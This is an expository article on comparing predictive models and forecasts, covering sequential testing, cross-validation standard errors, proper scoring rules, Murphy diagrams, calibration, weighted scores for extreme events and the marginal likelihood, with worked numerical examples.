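Some of these difficulties come from using the test for something it was not designed to do. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, a retrospective on the test, says that it was meant for comparing forecasts, not models, and that models can be compared more simply and convincingly using the full sample. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that the test would have been much less successful if economists had used it only on human judgements, such as survey forecasts, because such data are scarce.

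### Checking the score as results arrive

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of cases is fixed in advance. People often check the scores as they come in and stop once one model is significantly ahead, but each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) simulated 600 pairs of equally good forecasts and applied a one-sided 5% test. Checking after 150, 300, 450 and 600 pairs, and stopping at the first significant result, gave a false positive 12% of the time.

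The alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose Ben forecasts a 0.9 chance of rain every day, while Ada forecasts 0.7. Their expected Brier scores are equal if the true chance is 0.8, and a bet on dry weather at odds of 4 to 1 is then fair. If Ben's forecast is at least as good as Ada's, the true chance is 0.8 or more, and the bet makes no profit on average.

Someone who doubts Ben could start with one dollar and bet an eighth of their money on dry weather every day. A dry day multiplies their money by 1.5, and a rainy day multiplies it by 0.875. Henzi and Ziegel call the running total an e-value. If Ben's forecasts are at least as good as Ada's every day, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The doubter can therefore check every day and declare Ada better as soon as the total reaches 20 dollars.

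If the true chance of rain is 0.7, this takes a little over 100 days on average. Staking an eighth makes the money grow fastest in that case. A different stake would slow the growth, but the 5% limit would still hold as long as the doubter chose each stake before seeing the outcome.

A test that can be stopped at any time is less likely to detect a real difference than an ordinary test with the number of cases fixed in advance. When Henzi and Ziegel applied both approaches to forecasts of rain at four European airports, the results largely agreed.

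Choe and Ramdas object that these e-values test a claim hardly anyone believes, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. If a forecaster is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days, enough data will disprove the claim that the rival is always at least as good. That result could easily mislead someone choosing between them. Rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport gave strong evidence that one method had sometimes beaten another, but not that it had done so on average.

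Another method gives an interval for the average difference in score so far, updated after each outcome. With 95% probability, every one of these intervals contains the true average for its point in time, however much that average drifts. The method needs scores with an upper limit, such as the Brier score, though a version exists for the log score with yes-or-no outcomes. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Under one formula, they are at least about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval with the same variance, so the same precision takes at least about 2.4 times as many cases.

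For the ten years of baseball, the final interval for the betting odds' lead over FiveThirtyEight is 0.0006 to 0.0027. The lead became clear after roughly 10,000 games. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to more than two models.

### Standard errors from cross-validation

With a single held-out set, the models are fixed before scoring, so the standard error reflects chance variation in the test cases but not in the data used to fit the models. Cross-validation fits a model several times on overlapping data, which makes it less clear what the average score estimates and how uncertain that average is.

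Bates and colleagues prove that in ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to many different training sets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the model we are going to use. If we add a multiple of any input to every outcome, least squares changes that input's coefficient by the same multiple and leaves every residual as it was. The cross-validation score doesn't change either, so it depends only on the residuals. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the coefficients and residuals are independent once the inputs are given, and so the score and the true error are independent too.

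As a result, if we kept the same inputs but collected new outcomes, cross-validation on the new data would be as informative about our original model's accuracy as cross-validation on the data we fitted it to. This matters little when there are many cases for each coefficient, because all training sets then give nearly the same model. Bates and colleagues also found that, for methods that shrink the coefficients, the score weakly tracks the fitted model's error.

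Bates and colleagues also found that the usual standard error can be too small. The formula s/√n treats the n cross-validated scores as independent, but every case helps to fit the models that predict the others, so the scores are correlated. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65. With 90 cases, an average correlation of less than 0.02 between pairs of scores is enough to cause an underestimate that large.

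We can't correct the problem by measuring the correlation, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no single formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance from one run of cross-validation for every model and score. But Sivula, Magnusson and Vehtari (2022), in *Unbiased estimator for the variance of the leave-one-out cross-validation estimator*, derive a formula for a simple Bayesian model that estimates a single mean and treats the variance of the data as known.

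Bates and colleagues propose a more general remedy, called nested cross-validation, which measures how wrong cross-validation tends to be:

1. Set aside one fold and run cross-validation on the rest.
2. Fit the model to all of the rest and calculate its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results.
4. Subtract the part of this that comes from the fold's limited size, which is the variance of its errors divided by the number of cases in it.
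5. Repeat for every fold and for many random ways of dividing the data, and average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the usual standard error. In a fuller set of simulations with 90 cases and 1,000 features, ordinary intervals missed 28% of the time and nested ones 13%, but the nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. Even in an ordinary regression with only 20 features, the usual intervals were unreliable until there were about 400 cases.

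Bates and colleagues suggest repeating the method over 200 random divisions of the data, which takes 3,000 fits with five folds. In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, Cao and Stringer (2026) get the same interval from one fit for several kinds of regression scored by squared error. They extend the leverage shortcut for leave-one-out to give the errors when whole folds are left out.

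These intervals are for the error of a single model, and Bates and colleagues did not test them on differences between models. They do cite earlier work showing that telling which of two models is better is in some sense easier than estimating how well either will do.

### Three situations where the standard error misleads

In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) studied the paired standard error for differences in log score, the formula that gave 1.29 for the ten tosses. They simulated thousands of data sets from known models so they could compare each estimated difference with the true one. The standard error worked well when one model was clearly better, but they identified three situations where it can be badly wrong.

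One is when the models make similar predictions. Suppose the larger of two regressions has one extra input, which is useless, and its fitted coefficient is z standard errors from zero. In a large sample with a known noise variance, the larger model's gain in total log score is approximately

estimated by leave-one-out: z²/2 − 1

true: −z²/2

The true difference and the leave-one-out estimate both average −0.5, so leave-one-out is right on average. But from one data set to another, the estimate rises when the true difference falls. If chance makes the useless input look important, with z = 2, leave-one-out puts the larger model ahead by 1 unit when it is behind by 2. The error in the estimate is z² − 1, which is strongly skewed however much data we have, so an interval based on a normal curve has the wrong shape.

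The standard error in this example is close to the absolute value of z. At z = 2 it is about twice the apparent gain, which correctly signals that the gain is uncertain. But if z is close to zero, the smaller model leads by almost 1 unit under leave-one-out, with a standard error near zero. The lead then looks decisive even though the two models predict almost identically. Sivula and colleagues note that choosing the wrong model does little harm in such cases. They suggest looking at the larger model's estimates for the extra terms, which may be more informative about how the models differ.

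The standard error can also mislead when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for. In some of the simulations, shifting one observation by 20 standard deviations biased the estimated difference, sometimes towards the wrong model. A standard error measures only variability, so even an accurate one would not reveal this bias. Sivula and colleagues advise checking the models against the data, and improving them if necessary, before comparing their scores.

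The third situation is a small sample. Sivula and colleagues consider the standard error less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations, even if the models are sound and their predictions differ, because it tends to be too small. Even more data are needed when the differences are small or the models are slightly wrong. The Bayesian bootstrap, a more elaborate method that resamples the individual differences, did no better in their tests. With 128 observations and a moderately useful extra input, a normal curve with the ordinary standard error described the uncertainty well, including for models of counts, curved relationships and grouped data.

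## Can two proper scoring rules rank the same models differently?

Yes, because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. The order of models that differ from the true distribution can depend on the rule, and real models nearly always differ from it to some degree. A larger sample can show that a gap between two models is not luck, but it cannot make two scoring rules rank them the same way.

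Suppose the true chance of a flood is 0.05 every month. One model always forecasts 0.001 and another always forecasts 0.12. The table shows how much worse each model's expected score is than the expected score from always forecasting 0.05.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 0.12 | 0.0049 | 0.029 |

The 0.001 model gets the better Brier score because 0.001 is closer to 0.05 than 0.12 is. The 0.12 model gets the better log score because that score depends more on ratios, and 0.001 is fifty times too low while 0.12 is only 2.4 times too high. In a thousand months with 50 floods, the 0.001 model's total log penalty is 239 higher than the 0.12 model's for the flood months and 120 lower for the other 950. Its total Brier penalty is only 11.2 higher for the flood months, because no single flood can add more than 1, and 13.7 lower for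 the others.

### Scores as averages over decisions

The disagreement makes more sense if we look at how people use the forecasts. Suppose a flood would cause £1,000 of damage to a house, and sandbags that prevent the damage cost £10 a month. Buying them is worthwhile if the chance of a flood that month is above 1%. In general, the owner should act when the chance is above a threshold θ, the cost of the precaution divided by the damage it prevents.

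We can score a forecast p by how much its user loses compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance. Measured as a share of the possible damage, the loss is

- θ if p is above θ and no flood comes, because the precaution was wasted
- 1 − θ if p is not above θ and a flood comes
- 0 otherwise

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of this loss over all thresholds, apart from some technical conditions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill and a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, which is 2:

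if no flood comes: ∫ 2θ dθ from 0 to p = p²

if a flood comes: ∫ 2(1 − θ) dθ from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

The log score comes from weighting each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The weight at θ is how sharply the arch-shaped graph of the expected score, described earlier, bends there.

Using a wrong forecast instead of the true probability changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the two. The 0.001 model therefore leads to bad decisions for people with thresholds between 0.1% and 5%, and the 0.12 model does so for thresholds between 5% and 12%. The owner with £10 sandbags has a threshold of 1%. An owner who follows the 0.001 model doesn't buy them and faces an expected £50 of damage a month, £40 more than the sandbags cost. If sandbags cost £100, an owner who follows the 0.12 model spends £100 a month to avoid an expected £50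 of damage. The 0.001 model does better on the Brier score because it leads to bad decisions over a narrower range of thresholds. The 0.12 model does better on the log score because that score weights low thresholds so heavily.

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions matter most. When all users share one threshold, such as the 10% risk of cancer used with the ADNEX model, we can calculate the loss at that threshold alone. Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%. Other rules spread their weight over many thresholds but favor some of them. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rules for training language models to make forecasts, including Beta(8,8), which is most sensitive to forecasts near 0.5, and Beta(2,8), which is more sensitive to low ones.

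It is best to announce the scoring rule before the test. Otherwise, someone could try several rules and report whichever one favours their model. Forecasters also need to know the rule in advance so they can work on the parts of their forecasts that most affect the score.

### Murphy diagrams

We can compare the models at every threshold instead of choosing weights. A Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots each model's average loss against the threshold. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, each model scores better under some proper rule.

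Ada had the better Brier and log scores over the five days of rain forecasts at the start. Their total losses at seven thresholds are:

| Threshold | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ada is well ahead at the middle thresholds, but Ben is ahead at 15% and 80%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 15% would have done better with Ben's forecasts, because Ben gave the dry second day a 10% chance of rain and Ada gave it 20%. A proper rule that puts most of its weight near 15% would rank Ben first.

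Curves can also cross by chance, even with much more data than this. Ehm and colleagues therefore plot the difference between two curves with a 95% confidence band. Checking every threshold takes little work, because each curve is made of straight lines that change only at the forecast probabilities.

In some cases, one model is guaranteed to do at least as well as another on average at every threshold. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities for the available information has an expected score at least as good as that of anyone using the same information, or part of it, under every proper rule. Proper rules also agree on how to order two forecasts of a single event when both are too low or both are too high. If the true chance is 0.05, every proper rule gives 0.02 at least as good an expected score as 0.001. The ranking of the flood models could change with the rule because 0.001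 was too low and 0.12 was too high.

Murphy diagrams also work for forecasts of an average or a quantile, such as the wind speed that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. They are harder to extend to forecasts of whole distributions. Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, notes that older mathematical results suggest it may be futile to list all the basic rules from which proper scores for such forecasts are built. For a numerical outcome, we can still draw a separate diagram for each event of interest, such as a temperature below zero.

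### Reversals in practice

The economist Andrew Patton pointed out, in work circulated in 2015 and published in 2020, that real forecasters hardly ever use their information perfectly. Two competing forecasters also often each know things the other doesn't. The ranking can then depend on the scoring rule, and Ehm and colleagues cite examples by Patton, Schervish, and Merkle and Steyvers in which it did.

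*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) reports that Merkle and Steyvers (2013) found a correlation of only 0.15 between models' ranks under the Brier score and their ranks under the log score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rules gave the same order, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated.

*ScoringBench* ranks models on 101 data sets using dozens of scores, and the ranking changes with the score. The models predict one column of a table from the others. Many are neural networks trained in advance on other tables, and they can make predictions for a new table without being refitted. In the results from September 2026, the two leading models under the CRPS had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. The gaps among the leaders were negligible by the usual standards for effect sizes, so choosing one over another makes little difference. The leading group was still clearly better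 than older methods such as boosted decision trees.

*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, by the same three researchers, gives a simpler example. Two models predict a curve, and each gives a single number with no uncertainty. Model A is off by 0.1 everywhere. Model B is exactly right over 93% of the range and off by 2 over the rest. The scores come from a family that raises the distances in the CRPS formula to a power between 0 and 2. For single-number forecasts, the score is the error raised to that power, so lower is better. With a power of 0.2, B scores better, averaging 0.08 against 0.63 for A. With a power of 1, which gives the CRPS itself, A scores better, averaging 0.10 against 0.13 for B. Both scores are strictly proper, and they rank the models differently because a low power makes a large error count only slightly more than a small one.

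The model that does best under a particular score is not always the one fitted with it. Landsgesell and colleagues adjusted one of the pretrained networks with different scores. The version adjusted with a power of 0.5 was among the best at every power they tested, while other versions often beat those adjusted with higher powers, even at the powers used to adjust them. So it is worth trying several scores for fitting, even after choosing the one for the final comparison.

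### The dispute over the log score

The most common disagreement is about whether to use the log score. Its defenders first point out that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Suppose two forecasters both give a football team a 50% chance of winning, and it wins. One split the remaining 50% equally between a draw and a loss, and the other put it all on a draw. Their log scores are equal, but their Brier scores are 0.19 and 0.25. With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that ignores how a forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen.

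The log score also has a meaning in betting. Suppose Ada and Ben each start with £1, and every day a bookmaker pays back twice the stake on the correct result. Each day they bet all their money, split between rain and dry in proportion to the probabilities they forecast. After the five days Ada has £6.77 and Ben has £1.87. The ratio is 3.6, which is the exponential of the difference between their total log scores. The ratio would be the same at any other odds, as long as both got the same ones.

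In data compression, the log score measures the length of a message. An efficient code uses short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes, and the ideal length for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. Recording the five days of weather would take 5 bits without any forecasts, about 4.1 with a code based on Ben's forecasts and about 2.2 with one based on Ada's. (The ideal lengths are not whole numbers, but a code for a long series can come close to them on average.)

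A more practical argument is that the Brier score barely separates models that give rare events very different probabilities. Suppose something happens 10 times in 10,000 cases, and one model gives it a chance of one in a thousand while another gives it one in a million. Their total Brier scores are both about 10 and differ by only 0.01, while their total log scores differ by 59. An insurer would care a great deal about the difference between these models.

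The main objection to the logarithmic score is that a single case can decide the result, since the penalty is infinite when an event given probability zero happens. A common fix is to replace forecasts too close to 0 or 1 with a fixed limit, but the limit is arbitrary and affects the score. In a test of 100 cases, one such event adds 0.07 to the average score with a limit of 0.001, and 0.14 with a limit of one in a million.

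*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that when some outcomes are wrongly recorded, forecasters can improve their log scores by moving extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.001, but 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, so the event appears to happen about 2.1% of the time. The true probability then has a worse expected log score than a forecast of 0.021 (0.146 against 0.102). The error affects the Brier score much less (0.0209 against 0.0205). The paper recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

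Outliers can also decide a comparison when the data are recorded correctly. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, consider data in which 80% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. One model is a normal distribution that exactly matches the 80%. The other is a heavy-tailed curve, a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, wrongly centred on 3. Their expected scores are:

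| Score | Normal model | Heavy-tailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, typical 80% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Log score, other 20% | 50.9 | 5.6 |
| Log score, all outcomes | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| CRPS, all outcomes | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The log score favours the heavy-tailed model, although that model describes most of the data badly. The CRPS favours the normal model, because its penalty for a distant outcome grows only in proportion to the distance. Another solution, from Choi and colleagues, is to fit and compare the models with scores that limit the penalty for giving an outcome very low density. One such score, equivalent to the quadratic score from the sea-level pressure study, also favours the normal model here.

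Which score is better in this example depends on what the extreme outcomes are. About 12% of outcomes are more than 5 away from zero. The normal model gives this a probability of less than one in a million, and the heavy-tailed model gives it 10%. If the extreme values are errors from a faulty instrument, a robust score is the better choice. If they are real losses on an investment, relying on the normal model could ruin an investor, so the log score is better because it ranks that model lower. In either case, a model that combined a narrow and a wide normal curve would beat both models.

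The CRPS has weaknesses too. It adds up Brier scores, so it is not very sensitive to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that fitting a model with the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood, as it did in the sea-level pressure study.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

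A total score doesn't reveal what is wrong with a model. The Brier score can be split into parts that help with this. We group the cases by forecast probability and compare each group's forecast with how often the event happened. Suppose a forecaster uses only three probabilities over 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | (Forecast − frequency)² | (Frequency − 0.3)² |
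|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average over days | | | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

The average in the fifth column measures miscalibration, and is 0 when every forecast matches the observed frequency. The average in the last column is the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. The uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain multiplied by the frequency of dry days, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it is the same for every forecaster. The Brier score is

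miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.005 − 0.07 + 0.21 = 0.145

Someone who forecast 0.3 every day would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and would score 0.21. The first forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but much more useful. Replacing each of the first forecaster's three forecasts with the frequency observed in its group would improve the score only to 0.14.

Even this small gain may be due to chance. With only 20 days in a group, the frequency of rain would vary even if the true probability were exactly 0.9. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster using the same three probabilities on the same numbers of days, the miscalibration term would average 0.0042, almost as much as the 0.005 here. This average grows with the number of groups. If every forecast is different, each group contains one day and the miscalibration term equals the entire Brier score.

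*Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every proper rule has a similar split. The miscalibration term is the average divergence between each forecast and the frequency in its group, and the rest of the score, called refinement, equals the uncertainty minus the resolution. This split also helps explain why rankings change. In the example, the 0.4 forecasts account for 60% of the miscalibration under the Brier score but only 42% under the log score, which penalizes the overconfident 0.9 forecasts more heavily.

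### Sharpness subject to calibration

For a numerical outcome, we can check calibration by recording the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the one observed. If the forecasts are correct, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. According to *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017), a U-shape suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are consistently too high or too low. An average score can't show the direction of an error.

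A flat histogram is not enough, though. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes. Each came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and its own mean, which varied from case to case. They compared four forecasters:

- The ideal forecaster gives the true distribution every time.
- The climatological forecaster ignores the changing mean and always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes.
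- The unfocused forecaster knows the mean but puts half the probability on a curve shifted up or down by 1, at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the scientist who devised the example, knows the mean but makes one of three errors at random. The forecast is 0.5 too high, 0.5 too low, or 30% too wide.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
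| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All four histograms were essentially flat, including the one for Hamill's forecaster, whose forecasts were all wrong but whose errors cancelled out. The forecasters differed in sharpness, or how concentrated their distributions were. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

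This aim is useful for diagnosing problems, but it doesn't replace a proper score. A calibration check over all cases can miss errors that cancel. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that pass such a check yet are sharper on average than the true distributions. The intervals described earlier, which were designed for the smallest average width, had the same fault. A proper score accounts for both calibration and sharpness, and in the simulation both the CRPS and the log score ranked the ideal forecaster first.

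### Scoring extreme events

After a disastrous storm, people ask who predicted it. Forecasters who expect to be judged only on disasters have a reason to predict disaster every time. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 5% every day, an honest forecaster says 5%, and an alarmist always says 90%. On the days when a storm came, the honest forecaster has a Brier score of 0.90 and the alarmist has 0.01, where lower is better. Over all days, the honest forecaster averages 0.05 and the alarmist 0.77. The paper *Forecaster's Dilemma*, cited earlier on the Diebold–Mariano test, gives this problem its name.

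Selecting cases by their outcomes causes this problem for every proper score, because it changes the distribution the forecasts are compared with. If we score only winds above 100 km/h, the forecast that scores best on average is the distribution of winds given that they exceed 100 km/h, which gives a calm day zero probability. We can safely select cases using information available when the forecasts were made, such as the season or a storm warning already in force.

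To focus on extremes without rewarding alarmists, we can score every case but give more weight to some parts of the distribution. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each threshold x by a weight w(x) before adding them up:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

With a weight of 1 above 100 km/h and 0 below, the score depends only on the probabilities the forecast gives to winds above 100 km/h, but a false alarm on a calm day still worsens the score. It is proper for the same reason as the ordinary CRPS, though not strictly proper, because it ignores how the forecast divides probability among weaker winds.

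The censored likelihood score adapts the log score in the same way. It uses the forecast density when the outcome is above the limit, and the total forecast probability of falling below the limit otherwise.

Suppose wind speed, in suitable units, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and values above 2 count as extreme. An honest forecaster gives this distribution, and an alarmist gives one with a mean of 2. Their expected scores are:

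| Method | Honest | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, extreme outcomes only | 3.79 | 1.05 |
| Log score, all outcomes | 1.42 | 3.42 |
| Censored likelihood score, all outcomes | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes | 0.008 | 0.119 |

Only the method that discards ordinary outcomes favours the alarmist.

Weighted scores can also help to fit models. Wessel and colleagues tried this on UK wind speed forecasts, with models ranging from simple formulas to neural networks. When fitted in the usual way, none of the models gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, and making them more flexible didn't solve the problem. Fitting them with a weighted score improved the forecasts of extreme winds but made those of ordinary winds worse. Extreme events are also rare, so even with a suitable score it can take a very large sample to tell which model predicts them better.

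## When should something other than held-out score decide between models?

A held-out score estimates how well a fitted model will predict more data of the same kind, but some questions require something else. The marginal likelihood is the main tool for a physicist who wants to know how well a theory predicted the data before anyone adjusted it to fit them. A doctor who wants to know what will happen if patients change their habits needs a causal explanation, because observing those habits may not reveal the effect of changing them.

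### The marginal likelihood is a forecasting score

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a Bayesian model gives to all the data, averaged over its prior. In the ten-toss example, model B has a uniform prior on the chance of heads, θ. The probability it gives to a particular sequence of seven heads and three tails is therefore

∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 1/1320

Model A, which always forecasts 0.5, gives the same sequence a probability of 1/1024. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two probabilities, is 1.29 in favour of A. Someone who thought the models equally plausible beforehand should now give A a probability of 56%.

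This calculation holds nothing out, but it still measures forecasts of unseen data. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that the model would have forecast for the next outcome, knowing only the earlier ones. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

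−ln(marginal likelihood) = sum of the one-step-ahead log scores

This is the identity behind Dawid's prequential approach. Suppose the seven heads come first. B's forecasts for them are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, and its forecasts for the three tails are 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11. The product of all ten is 1/1320, so B's total log score is 7.19, against 6.93 for A. The difference of 0.25 is the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

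The total is the same for every order of the tosses because it uses the log score. B's total log score is ln 12, or 2.48, whether the tosses land head, head, tail or head, tail, head, but its total Brier score is 0.92 for the first order and 0.94 for the second. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, for Bayesian models of data with no natural order, only the log score has this property.

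### Forecasts made from almost no data

Since the order doesn't matter, we can average over all possible orders. The forecast made after m outcomes then becomes an average over every way of fitting the model to m cases and scoring it on one of the others. Fong and Holmes use this to show that the marginal likelihood is a form of cross-validation. If S(p) is the average log score per case when p cases are left out, then

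−ln(marginal likelihood) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

Porta Mana (2019) derives an equivalent result in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, expressing the log-likelihood as an average of leave-one-out log-scores over all subsets of the data.

For the ten tosses, B's average score is 0.69 with no tosses to learn from, 0.73 with two, and 0.71 with nine. Leave-one-out uses only the average for nine tosses, while the marginal likelihood gives equal weight to all ten averages, from zero tosses to nine. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from forecasts based, on average, on less than 5% of the data. One term uses no data and depends only on the prior.

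B's early forecasts are not bad, because a chance of heads can only lie between 0 and 1. Early forecasts matter much more for a parameter that can take any value. Suppose 100 measurements have a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.3. One model fixes the true mean at 0, and the other estimates it, starting from a normal prior centred on 0. The Bayes factor is 8.6 in favour of estimating the mean if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, but 11 in favour of fixing it at 0 if the prior has a standard deviation of 100. After 100 measurements, the two priors lead to almost identical forecasts, and leave-one-out favours estimating the mean by about 3.5 units with either prior.

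Nearly all of the change comes from the first forecast. With the wide prior, this forecast spreads its probability over hundreds of units, so values near zero get very low density. If the first measurement is 0.3, the forecast's log score is 5.5 with the wide prior and 1.3 with the narrow one. Widening the prior far enough will make the marginal likelihood favour the simpler model, whatever the data, even though a wider prior may look cautious. This effect is known as Lindley's paradox.

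Fong and Holmes show the same effect with 100 simulated points scattered around a straight line. They compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve, using priors of different widths for the slope and curvature. The table shows the negative log marginal likelihood, so lower is better.

| Prior variance | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158.8 | 155.6 | 156.1 |
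| 1 | 158.8 | 156.3 | 157.8 |
| 10,000 | 158.8 | 160.8 | 166.9 |

The constant model wins under the widest prior. Fong and Holmes suggest scoring only the forecasts made after an initial training phase, such as the first 10% or 50% of the data, and averaging the scores over many random choices of training data. With 10% of the data used for training, the straight-line model wins under all three priors.

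Some analysts use a prior spread evenly over the whole number line. No constant height gives this prior a total probability of 1, so the height is arbitrary, which makes the marginal likelihood arbitrary too. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid the problem by replacing the log score with proper rules that depend only on how the logarithm of the density changes near the outcome. Multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change these scores, so the prior's arbitrary height has no effect on them.

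### Testing a hypothesis or choosing a fitted model

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood should be sensitive to the prior, because it measures how well a hypothesis, including its prior, predicted the data. They consider it a mistake to use it to choose the fitted model that will predict best. Their example is the slow shift in Mercury's orbit. General relativity allows only one value for the shift, while an undiscovered planet could have explained many values. Both fit the observed shift, but general relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood because it gave that value far more probability in advance.

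To show how the two aims can conflict, Lotfi and colleagues simulated 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves with nine different frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. Both used the same prior for the size of each wave, which was much too wide for the higher frequencies. With more than 50 points, the nine-frequency model predicted the next point better. But its early forecasts had been so poor that the marginal likelihood still favoured the three-frequency model by 25 units at 100 points, and continued to favour it until there were 297 points. A prior that gave more weight to smaller waves at higher frequencies solved the problem, allowing the nine-frequency model to predict well with both small and large amounts of data.

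They also compared 25 neural networks that classify images. With a narrow prior on the networks' parameters, those with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on new images. With wide priors the relationship was reversed, even though the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy. This is partly because the marginal likelihood of such large models has to be approximated. The approximation replaces the posterior with a single bell-shaped peak, and is especially sensitive to the width of the prior and the number of parameters.

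Lotfi and colleagues recommend dropping the early forecasts from the total, much as Fong and Holmes do. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the shortened total can still favor the worse model when data are scarce. The remaining forecasts come from models fitted to less data than the final model. A model that predicted better for most of that period can have the better total even if its rival has recently begun to predict better.

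Marginal likelihoods can also overfit if someone chooses the prior after seeing the data, just as AIC can if someone presents a fitted curve as a new model with no adjustable coefficients. For example, if the prior of a third model of the ten tosses put all its probability on the observed frequency of 0.7, that model would beat A by a Bayes factor of 2.3.

How much weight early forecasts deserve depends on how people will use the model. A hospital that has fitted a model to 50,000 patients has no reason to care how well it would have predicted after the first ten. But if hundreds of small clinics will each fit the model to their own few patients, its performance with little data matters most.

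### Finding the true model or predicting well

Calculating a marginal likelihood can be difficult, so many people use an approximation called the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. On the scale of total log scores, it is

in-sample total log score + (k/2) ln n

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of cases. (Most software reports twice this amount.) For the ten tosses, B's total is 6.11 + 1.15 = 7.26, close to the exact 7.19.

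The logarithm in BIC's penalty comes from the early forecasts. When we fit k parameters to m cases, errors in the parameters worsen the expected log score of the next forecast by about k/(2m). Summing this from m = 1 to n gives roughly (k/2) ln n. AIC's penalty is only k, because AIC estimates the score of a model fitted to all n cases. BIC's penalty is therefore larger when n is at least 8, and the gap grows with n.

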